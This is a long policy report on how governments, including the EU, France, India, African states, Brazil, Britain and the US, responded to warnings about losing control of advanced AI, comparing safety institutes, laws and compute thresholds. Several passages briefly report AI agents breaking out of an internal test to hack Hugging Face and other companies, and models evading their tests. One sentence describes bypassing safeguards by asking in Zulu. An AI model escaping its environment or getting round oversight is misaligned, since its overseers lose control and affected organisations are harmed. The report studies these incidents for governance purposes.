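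The package left the duties for models with systemic risk, the rules closest to the warnings about loss of control, in place and on schedule. It also proposed more central supervision by giving the AI Office authority over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. But it would delay the high-risk rules, so job applicants would wait longer for protection from biased algorithms. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, while the systemic-risk duties affect a handful of mostly American developers. That difference probably explains the separate timetables better than any judgement about which danger is worse.

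The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order developers to reduce risks, and take models off the EU market. The highest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

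The law's origin in product safety may leave a gap, because product laws apply mainly to what companies sell or supply. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal test. The code asks its signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. It is less certain how far the Commission could act against a company that kept a dangerous model only for its own use outside Europe.

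### France between safety and independence

France nearly kept binding duties for these models out of the AI Act. In November 2023, weeks after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, it joined Germany and Italy in a paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. The three governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models, and they proposed no penalties at first. France had a national developer to protect, Mistral AI, which had started that spring and was advised by Cédric O, a former French digital minister. When negotiators still agreed on binding rules in December, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

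This resistance had a serious argument behind it. Rules burden start-ups more than large companies, so rules meant to restrain the American leaders may leave Europe without a competitor. But the Act's threshold spared smaller models, and Mistral's independence was limited. In February 2024, less than a month after the member states had approved the text, the company announced a partnership with Microsoft.

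Macron returned to the subject of independence at the UN in September 2026. As 정 reports, he proposed that countries pool their money and computing power to build advanced open-source models, because nobody wants to be a vassal of a great power. He presented this as a third way between the United States and China. A country such as Senegal or Portugal could then run a capable model on its own computers, without fear that Washington or Beijing might cut off access. This would also partly address Britain's worry about losing access to frontier models.

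*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall an AI model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Users who retrain an open model sometimes weaken its safeguards by accident. The paper argues that developers should publish a powerful model only when credible evidence shows that they can manage its risks. Countries building a model together could meet that condition by agreeing on tests beforehand and withholding the weights from the public if the model failed. The model would still be useful to them because they could share the weights among themselves.

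Macron adopted part of the warning by hosting the November 2026 meeting, since the resulting Paris call mentions loss of control and Mistral signed it. But he reinterprets the warning, especially in his more distinctively French remedy. Unlike the American open letters, he also blames dependence on two powers and wants more countries to build frontier AI. He may still be sincere about the risk. France would show that it had adopted the warning more fully if it supported strict enforcement of the AI Act against Mistral, or agreed to delay the shared model after a failed safety test.

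### Regulating powerful models without AGI

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that highly capable models already need urgent governance and that governments don't need a story about superintelligence to justify it. The paper takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating AGI as inevitable, because politicians who assume it is coming ask how to make it safe and stop asking whether anybody should build it.

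Loi and colleagues' other main objection is to the arithmetic behind some warnings. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that extinction would prevent the lives of trillions of future people. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss far larger than any good a hospital, court or labour law could do. Loi and colleagues object that the 1% is a personal judgement, unlike the known odds of a coin toss, and that rights and dignity can't be included in the calculation. They add that slower routes to disaster get too little attention because they are harder to model. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against any serious threat.

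This is a strong objection to letting one calculation set all priorities. It is a weaker objection to worrying about extinction, because even without counting future generations, a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The dispute is then about whether 1% is anywhere near right, and no method settles that.

Loi and colleagues also repeat the charge that extinction is a convenient subject for companies. This charge was more convincing when companies only had to talk about extinction. The AI Act now requires tests and reports on loss of control, with possible fines, and Meta objected to the code that explains how to comply.

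Özcan and colleagues had the opposite worry, though they were writing two months earlier and about open-weight models. They argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake". Their argument depends on irreversibility, so it is strongest for a model that anyone can download and weaker for one that its developer can still switch off, unless the model could prevent that.

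The two positions overlap more than their tone suggests, because AlgorithmWatch also wants "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". Their supporters would probably disagree about what a regulator should study if it could fund only one new team. The team could study whether chatbots mislead voters, which AlgorithmWatch has documented in regional elections in Germany, or whether a model can copy itself to another computer, which might never happen outside a laboratory. In 2025, the case for the second choice rested partly on a hypothetical scenario. Since the breach of Hugging Face, a regulator can justify testing whether agents stay within their limits by citing an actual incident, without mentioning AGI.

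## India, Africa and Latin America: access, dependence and present harms

British ministers worry that American companies might withhold their best models. Most countries in Africa and Latin America depend on foreign models just as heavily and have less to bargain with. India has more engineers and a larger market, but it also imports the most capable systems. None of these governments could stop a leading laboratory from training a dangerous model, so people who warn about advanced AI are asking them to support limits on models that others are building.

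### Why access matters

Supporters of the access framing begin their argument with dependence. For example, if hospitals in Ghana use an American model to read X-rays, the developer sets the price and chooses which languages to improve, and either the developer or the US government can cut the hospitals off. The temporary American restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that the danger of a cutoff is real.

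Ghana couldn't easily build a replacement. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite an estimate that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027. Almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States, and only 27% of people in low-income countries have access to the internet. Okolo and Raji call this technological colonialism, because poorer countries have to adopt systems that companies designed for other places.

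The kind of limit determines whether restraint would make the leading countries' advantage permanent, as supporters of this framing fear. Restrictions on chip exports or open-weight models hurt importers directly, while a pause in training the next frontier model would hurt them less. Ghana's hospitals would keep the models they already use, and its engineers would have time to catch up. But a pause would also delay any help the next model might give to malaria research, which matters more in Ghana than in Norway.

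### India: innovation over restraint

The summit series had dropped "safety" from its name before India hosted it, though India is often said to have replaced the word with "impact". The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park was followed by the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. India did reduce safety's place on the agenda, making "Safe and trusted AI" one of seven working groups, alongside others on skills, science and wider access to AI resources.

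In Paris in 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had already acknowledged that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans. He answered that only humans hold the key to their shared future, but drew no particular policy from the warning.

The Indian technology ministry's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 follow the same pattern. They list loss of control as a risk, but one of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and they conclude that India doesn't need a separate AI law for now. They also call for an Indian method of assessing risk based on empirical evidence of harm. This works well for fraud or deepfakes, whose victims can report what happened, but badly for loss of control, because there may be no evidence before the catastrophe. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gives Indian officials some empirical evidence, and their response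 to it would show how seriously they take the risk of losing control.

The committee that drafted the guidelines knew about the warnings when it emphasized innovation. Its chair, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, also represented India on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report.

Indian officials have not always put innovation first. At Bletchley Park in 2023, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, argued that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation with social media, and that toxicity and misinformation had followed. His position conflicts with the later guidelines. He based it on harms that India had already experienced, not on fears of superintelligence. Someone who shared his view could support strict rules for chatbots without having an opinion on whether a model might escape human control.

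### An African definition of safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest African statement on the subject. Most of its 25 authors work at African institutions, though a few are at Oxford, Cambridge and other universities abroad. They define AI safety as a field that deals with the "security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, and existential risks" of frontier models, a definition that includes existential risk but lists it last.

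Most of the paper is about harms that Africans already face or can expect soon. Police in Uganda have used facial recognition cameras, which activists fear will help suppress dissent. In Ghana, fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for money by phone. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, by an industry association's estimate, and many do outsourced work that AI could take over. A weaker example, given as evidence on AI surveillance, is the Nigerian government's request for power to delete posts on Twitter, which is censorship but hardly an AI risk.

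Segun and colleagues borrow their three groups of risks from the International AI Safety Report, but they change what "loss of control" means. The international report treats it as a malfunction. The African paper puts it under malicious use, together with the militarisation of AI, and gives the example of armed groups that might hijack military technology. A drone that terrorists have captured is still under human control, though not its owners' control. The change is reasonable for countries where armed groups raid military bases, but it could mislead a negotiator who assumes that everyone means the same thing by the term.

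The paper ends with a five-point plan:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, and above all protect the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms.
2. Create an African AI Safety Institute to test local models, study regional risks and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Teach the public, students and officials about AI and its risks.
4. Build an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
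5. Hold a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security for at least ten years.

The institute is the part closest to the precautionary warnings. It also shows how access and safety can support each other, because a country without computing power can't check a foreign company's claims about its model. The language tests may matter outside Africa too, because an English speaker with a translation program can get around any safeguard that fails in Zulu. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 would answer some dangerous requests in languages such as Zulu that it had refused in English.

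The yearly forum could be the most practical proposal because it would also negotiate with technology companies for the African Union's 55 members. A company can more easily ignore Malawi's request for early access to safety tests than the same request from the whole continent.

African governments have done little of this so far. The Global Index on Responsible AI covered 41 African countries and found laws, government actions or private initiatives on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI in only 11. Only Kenya had all three. The threshold was low, since Kenya's evidence included a plan that called for a future AI strategy and more research. The index stops in November 2023, so it leaves out later work such as South Africa's draft AI policy. Several people who wrote the African agenda also work for the centre that produces the index, and they are using its results to argue for a new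 institute in their own field. The gap they describe is probably real, but an independent and more recent count would be better evidence.

The African Union's AI strategy, published in July 2024, has different priorities from the Western warnings. Okolo and Raji list its four kinds of risk: environmental damage, faults such as bias, wider effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values. Loss of control is not a separate category, but the strategy calls for governments to develop rules for the safety of "advanced and complex AI Systems", which could cover it.

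### Why South Africa and Kenya signed the September call

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, spoke about AI risks in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, eight days before the Call for Control appeared. He was at a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. According to SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he told the other leaders to listen to the developers of the most powerful systems. He listed their warnings, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to systems that people may find difficult to control.

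Ramaphosa named Dario Amodei and agreed with him that AI companies should face outside checks and government oversight, as aviation and nuclear power do. Amodei had published his essay calling for slower development the day before. allAfrica's headline, *Ramaphosa Urges Caution On AI Advancements, Echoing Developers* (2026), makes the same connection. Few examples show as directly how an American executive's warning can reach another country's head of state.

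Ramaphosa adopted only part of Amodei's message. SAnews quotes him saying that people should "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly", and he asked for safeguards that grow stronger as models do, not for a slowdown. He also called for investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing countries, which Amodei's appeal to fellow companies had no need to include. South Africa proposed that BRICS create a body for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, with mandatory reporting of serious incidents. *Ramaphosa warns against 'reckless' AI approach* (Mzekandaba, 2026) links the proposal to AI models that had escaped test environments to hack companies.

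Much of this resembles the text Ramaphosa signed on 21 September. His main addition is sovereign capacity, which the copy published by Finland's president includes only in a weaker form, as access to expertise and trusted evaluation. He therefore gave up little by signing. Brazil, Russia, India and China, the founders of BRICS, were not among the first signatories, so his argument seems to have persuaded the Nordic initiators' circle more easily than his own group.

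Kenya's reasons are harder to establish, because President William Ruto's reported statements from that week concern wider subjects. On 23 September he told the General Assembly that the UN's structures contradict the equality of states it proclaims, according to allAfrica's *Equality 'Ends At the Doors of the Security Council'* (2026). He wanted to reform the Security Council and a financial system "built for another age". That complaint gives him a good reason to help design a new international institution before others fix its rules. Kenya had also joined the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, the only African country to do so.

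Ruto was also seeking access to AI at the time. He met US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in New York, and allAfrica's *Ruto, Rubio Discuss Trade, Ai and Regional Security During New York Talks* (2026) reports that they discussed AI for health, education and financial services. Kenya had signed a call for international control while seeking cooperation from the government most opposed to it. These positions are compatible, since a country can want both better tools and a say in how their makers test them. Holding both would become difficult if Washington made access conditional on staying out of such agreements.

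### Latin America: Brazil and Chile

Brazil's general AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, is based on a draft that a commission of jurists gave the Senate in December 2022. That was days after the release of ChatGPT and months before the open letters, so the warnings of 2023 can't have prompted the draft. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 would prohibit some uses, including autonomous weapons, and give people rights when AI makes important decisions about them. For example, if a bank's algorithm refused a customer a loan, the customer could ask for an explanation and a human review. Developers would also have to pay for copyrighted works they use in training.

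All of these measures concern the power that companies and public bodies have over citizens, workers and artists, so a government can justify them without believing that AGI is possible. The companies also had some success in the Senate, where senators removed social media recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems before the vote. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies.

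Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has warned about corporate power in AI for years. At the UN in 2024 he described the inequalities in AI as an "oligopoly of knowledge". A year later he told the General Assembly that Brazil had sent bills on digital market competition and data centres to its congress, according to a transcript by Rev. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026 he called for UN-led AI governance, according to ANBA's *Brazil’s Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Lula calls for global AI governance to prevent deepening inequalities* (2026) reports that he feared a few countries and corporations would gain too much power. *Lula Calls for UN-Led AI Governance to Prevent Tech Domination* summarises the same speech, in which he said that control of computing power and data by a few conglomerates was domination, not innovation.

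Lula's UN speech of 22 September 2026 came the day after the Call for Control and just before Trump's attack on "globalist" regulation. Xinhua reports that he called for the regulation of large technology companies as well as AI. *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Brasil de Fato, gives more attention to the rest of his argument, and puts his criticism of "techno-oligarchs" next to online betting and the six-day working week. Lula groups AI with other businesses that profit at the expense of ordinary people. Pizarro (2026), in *Lula x Trump*, points out that the speech's main line, that Brazil does not fit in anyone's backyard, also served his campaign for re-election.

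Breaking up large companies or taxing them would do little to keep a particular model under control. It could make control harder, because more competitors might race each other with less money for safety. But requiring companies to disclose how they test their models would help both to limit their power and to keep models under control. The call that Norway and Finland published contains such a demand and builds on the UN, as Lula wants, yet Brazil was not among its first signatories. One reason may be that the call does not mention market concentration.

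Chile endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and the ministers' statement in Seoul, whereas Brazil endorsed only the first. At home, though, Chile deals mostly with other dangers. In May 2024, President Gabriel Boric's government sent Congress an AI bill that sorts systems by the risk of their use, much as the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The bill would prohibit practices such as manipulating people without their knowledge and put stricter duties on high-risk systems.

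Chile also treats dependence as something engineers can reduce. Its national AI centre, CENIA, leads the development of Latam-GPT, an open language model trained on material from across the region. A teacher in Peru might get better answers about local history from it than from an American model. Latam-GPT gives the region more control over ordinary uses of AI, but it is not meant to compete with frontier models, so it gives the region no control over the advanced systems that the warnings are about.

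### Do the warnings repeat a colonial pattern?

Critics of the warnings have combined these complaints into a broader charge that outsiders are deciding what is good for poorer countries, as they did under colonial rule. They say researchers and executives in rich countries treat a future machine as the gravest danger, rather than the surveillance, lost work or electronic waste that poorer countries already deal with. These researchers and executives then propose limits that their own countries will write and enforce. As a result, poorer countries must wait longer for the benefits of AI, though they had little part in creating the danger.

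Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. People in Nairobi thus bore some of the burden of making an American product safe.

India has long made a similar complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it has never joined. The treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being while all other members go without. Some proposals for superintelligence are open to the same objection. If an agreement let today's leading laboratories keep their most capable models and stopped everyone else at a lower level, India would probably see it as another club of privileged powers. A ban that applied to every laboratory would be fairer, although the leaders would still have better chips.

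In a more radical criticism, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement in 2024. That history can explain why some people imagine the future as they do, but it can't show whether a capable system would resist correction. An engineer with no interest in those ideas could start to worry about this after watching a model evade its tests.

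A common reply to the colonial charge is that a catastrophe would reach everyone. An engineered disease would spread to Lagos as well as London, and would probably do more damage where hospitals are short of staff. Countries with weak defences would be the easiest targets for AI agents that attack computers. Segun and colleagues accept this argument and say that the risks of frontier models are universal even though their effects will be unequal. One of them, Cecil Abungu, had already co-written a 2024 paper titled "Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI".

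Poor countries also demand precaution from rich ones. Small island states did so in the climate negotiations, where they had done little to cause climate change but could lose their land to it. African states could likewise demand that the United States and China slow down AI development, because Africans would share in a disaster without having had a say in the decision to risk it.

The reply is convincing about the danger but doesn't settle who should bear the burden of caution. On the environment, the Rio Declaration gave states "common but differentiated responsibilities", with more expected of rich countries. An equivalent for AI could limit only the training of new frontier models while guaranteeing poorer countries affordable access to existing ones and money for their own evaluators. The charge of colonialism would be much weaker against such an agreement, though it would remain strong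 if the agreement promised access only in its preamble and provided no funding.

### Who takes part

The lists of signatories make it possible to check how often these regions were involved in the texts most concerned with safety.

| Text | African countries | Latin American countries | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Brazil, Chile | Yes |
| Statement on safety testing, Bletchley, 2023 | None | None | No |
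| Leaders' declaration, Seoul, 2024 | None | None | No |
| Ministers' statement, Seoul, 2024 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Chile, Mexico | Yes |
| Call for Control, September 2026 (at launch) | Kenya, South Africa | None | No |
| Paris call, November 2026 (Dutch list) | Sierra Leone | None | No |

No text in the table has more than three African or two Latin American signatories. The small group that discussed testing with the companies at Bletchley included no countries from either region, and it did not include India. This is partly because the hosts of the first two summits chose whom to invite. Invitations explain less about the September call, which other leaders could join.

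Okolo and Raji attribute unequal participation to unequal resources. Universities in poorer countries often lack the computers and specialised staff to train AI researchers, and companies abroad offer higher salaries to those who do qualify. A government with few such experts has trouble finding someone to send to a meeting who can challenge a laboratory's claims. By July 2025, 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy. South Africa was not among them but became one of the two African signatories of the September call, so a country can take part in diplomacy before settling its policy at home.

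The term "Global Majority" hides large differences between countries. Okolo and Raji use it for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation. They rightly treat China as an exception, since it holds 69.7% of the world's AI patents, compared with 14.2% for the United States. India is a partial exception, with a growing industry and the ability to host a summit for most of the world, so a policy that suits India may not help Lesotho.

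Much of the research on these regions is written in English by people who want to change who governs AI, although most people in the regions speak other languages. This work is good evidence of what organised experts want, but weaker evidence of what a minister in Dakar or La Paz thinks about loss of control over AI. Interviews in French, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Kiswahili with the officials who decide whether to sign could show whether they reject the warning, have never had time to consider it, or accept it but object to who is asking.

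## Comparing the institutions and laws that resulted

By December 2026, governments had responded to the warnings mainly by setting up public bodies to test advanced models or by passing laws on the companies that build them, but few had done both. Britain had a large testing body but no law on frontier models, California had such a law but no testing body, and Brazil had neither.

### How AI safety institutes spread

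*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes three early institutes that closely resembled one another. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. All three were technical government bodies that dealt with the safety of advanced AI, and none could regulate companies. Their main work was testing. A tester might give an AI agent a computer and see whether it can break into another one, or ask a model for help with a dangerous experiment and have a biologist judge the answer.

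By October 2024 the European Union, Canada, France and Singapore also had similar bodies. Institutes probably spread quickly because a government can hire testers without passing a law, and companies have little reason to lobby against a body that can't punish them. Japan had hardly any results from abroad to learn from in early 2024, so it was more likely emulating Britain. Araujo and colleagues find that the British preparations for Bletchley heavily influenced all three early institutes.

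Some governments gave the role of AI safety institute to a body they already had. Singapore chose its Digital Trust Centre, first funded in 2022, and Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre's work had changed. Counting institutes can therefore overstate how far the warning had spread.

Critics complained that the institutes were too specialised, neglecting bias or national competitiveness, and that they duplicated the work of standards bodies. Critics also thought the institutes were too close to the companies, which is hard to avoid when testers need the companies' permission to test.

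The table shows the main testing bodies in early December 2026, although some of the budget figures are older.

| Jurisdiction | Testing body | Budget | Access to models before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements with five companies |
| California | None | None | None |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Voluntary |
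| European Union | AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up | Can demand access to check compliance, mainly for models on the EU market |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions | No comparable figure | Officials assess services that could influence public opinion |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of institutions | No comparable figure | No legal right |
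| Japan | AI Safety Institute | No comparable figure | No legal right |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | No comparable figure | No general right |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set it up | No legal right |
| Kenya | No established testing body, but a member of the international network | No comparable figure | No legal right |
| Brazil | None | None | None |

The United States has the most frontier laboratories but spends little on testing them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes an extra £120 million for the British institute as money for testing, research and technical standards. That sum would fund the American centre for about 16 years.

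The British institute's funding doesn't give it power over companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the institute tests the most powerful models before release. It can do so only with the developers' consent, and unlike the EU's AI Office, it can't keep a dangerous model off the market.

### Did new names change the work?

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Supporters of the present-harms framing had reason to object, but the institute kept working on loss of control. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about loss of control, and he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day.

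According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. Though it "remain[ed] highly uncertain", the institute believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

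Burnham responded with principles for Britain's G20 presidency. He wanted people to stay in control of AI, developers to report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. A body the government had created in response to a warning was now warning the government. The letter had less effect on domestic law, since the business secretary rejected a frontier AI law a week later.

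The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new purpose included defending American interests. That September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the centre, promised that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions (NIST, 2026). But the centre also gained access to more American models. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

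The centre received its present name after President Trump's "super intelligence" order of 29 September 2026. The new term also appears on NIST's web page *Super intelligence*, which the agency created in 2017 and last changed the day after the order. The page still describes research, testing, guidelines and standards, so the change seems to have affected little except the label.

Changes in leadership and publishing mattered more than the new name. ABC News reports that the government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has run the centre since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and Congress was asking why. The centre was renamed later, so the new name can't explain why the reports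 stopped.

The centre also lost influence within the government. Trump's June order on early access to frontier models gave the lead role to the Treasury and two security agencies, and only a consultative role to NIST.

In the autumn, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope the connection will bring the centre more money and attention. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee had approved a bill to give the centre a basis in law. A law would make the centre harder to close, but it wouldn't protect the centre's findings from interference unless Congress also required the centre to publish them.

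### The international network

Ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The AI Security Institute (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

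Removing "safety" from the name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to remain a member. An official who opposes all AI regulation can still want a reliable way to measure what a model does. The members had already planned to cooperate on testing, so the work may not have changed much. But the word "measurement" commits them to less, because they can use the same statistical methods to test whether a model evades its overseers or how well it answers customers' questions.

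The network's members don't benefit equally. The British and American institutes get information more directly because frontier companies work in their countries, as Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. She recommends that the two institutes share testing standards, software and definitions of incidents with the network by default, but normally withhold early access to models and any results from before a release, since a leak could help a rival or make companies stop cooperating.

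Under this proposal, Kenyan testers could use British software to examine a model that anyone can buy. But if the British institute found that an unreleased model could hack into banks, Kenya might not hear about it until after the release. The proposal protects the institutes' access to models, but the countries with the fewest defences would have to rely on others for warnings.

China, India and Brazil are not members of the network. China is setting up a broader organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. Governments that join only the Chinese organisation may therefore learn more about using AI than about testing it for loss of control.

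### Which laws bind developers

Laws are less common than testing bodies. Of these eleven jurisdictions, only California, the EU and South Korea impose legal duties that deal specifically with severe risks from the most capable models.

| Jurisdiction | Duties on developers | Incident reporting | Highest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | None for loss of control | None for loss of control | None | Not applicable |
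| California | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| Britain | None specific to frontier models | Planned through the cyber security bill | None | Not applicable |
| European Union | Test models, reduce systemic risks and protect models from theft | Serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
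| China | Register some services, have them assessed and label AI-generated content | Cybersecurity incidents | Fines and suspension of services | From 2023 |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks | Developers must monitor incidents and respond | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
| Japan | Cooperate with government policy | None specific to frontier models | None | 2025 |
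| India, Singapore and Kenya | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models | None | Not applicable |
| Brazil | Proposed in a bill that the Senate passed in 2024 | Proposed | Proposed | Not applicable |

A company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU, $1 million for one violation in California, and about $20,000 in South Korea. A large developer could treat the South Korean fine as a minor expense, though it might still obey the law to keep its reputation or win government contracts.

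Even the EU has reduced some of the pressure on companies. Tanner and colleagues report that its finalised simplification package postpones the duties for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, but not those for systemic risk.

### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which its parliament passed in December 2024, is mostly a law for building an AI industry. It supports data centres, training data and AI companies, and gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis. Developers of the most powerful systems must manage risks throughout a system's life and send the results to the science ministry. Companies must tell people when a product or service uses generative AI, and large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea.

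Requiring a local representative is a practical way for a smaller country to deal with foreign developers. If an American company ignored a safety question from Seoul, the ministry could hold someone in the country responsible. The small fines make the requirement less useful, but the government kept them small and postponed them because it wanted to reassure companies as well as regulate them.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, relies almost entirely on cooperation. The government can investigate AI uses that violate people's rights and advise the companies responsible, but the act includes no fines. Its supporters want Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Persuasion may work better in Japan than elsewhere because many companies are used to following informal guidance from ministries. An American developer with little business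 there would have less reason to follow such guidance.

Japan has tried to influence foreign developers through the Hiroshima AI Process, which it started as president of the G7 in 2023. Developers that take part promise to manage risks and can report publicly on what they do. The G7 updated the reporting system in May 2026. But a voluntary system depends heavily on governments' attention, and in the texts they adopted in June, G7 leaders didn't mention the process and gave priority to other subjects, such as children's safety online.

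Singapore has no general AI law and tries to gain influence by bringing researchers together. In April 2025 it gathered more than 100 experts, including Americans and Chinese, to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. The *Singapore Consensus* set priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after release. American and Chinese scientists can agree on the need for research into detecting deception in models, even if their governments would never agree to pause AI development.

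Singapore also has a commercial reason to promote trust in AI. The World Internet Conference lists Singapore's framework for generative AI, subtitled "Fostering a Trusted Ecosystem", as guidance for government, industry and researchers. A bank in Singapore is more likely to buy an AI system if it can check the system against accepted tests. This gives officials a reason to pay for testing even if they doubt that AI will escape control, but the reason is stronger for the reliability tests that customers want than for tests for rare disasters.

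All three countries present safety as a way to support industry rather than restrain it. This can be sincere, since aircraft makers also sell more planes when passengers trust them. But the two goals would conflict if a safety test showed that a profitable national model should not go on sale.

### A model between two thresholds

A law that places duties on the most capable models needs a way to identify them. The EU, California and South Korea do this partly by counting the calculations a developer uses to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments often discover what a model can do only after training or even release. They can know the amount of computing power much earlier, and a high threshold keeps the duties off small companies.

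The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and South Korea use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, and New York will use the same figure from January 2027. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, also used 10²⁶.

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. This is five times the EU's threshold but half of California's and South Korea's. If the company uses 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training takes about 72 days:

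5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 6.25 million seconds

The model would pass the European line after about two weeks. But the company would have to notify the European Commission earlier, because the two-week notification deadline starts when the company knows the model will pass the line.

If the company then improves the model with another 6 × 10²⁵ operations of training, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶. California's law counts later training by the same developer, so the model would exceed the higher threshold.

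| Place | After 5 × 10²⁵ operations | After 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model | The same duties |
| California | None of the frontier duties in SB 53 | Publish information about the model and report serious incidents; developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan |
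| South Korea | No safety duties based on computing power, though the rules on telling users about AI still apply | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents and report to the ministry, if the system also meets the government's criteria for how advanced and risky it is |

A company that sells its model everywhere will probably do the European tests once and use the results in other countries, so the stricter threshold may also protect people outside Europe. But a company that doesn't sell in Europe could train and release a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations in California without any of these duties.

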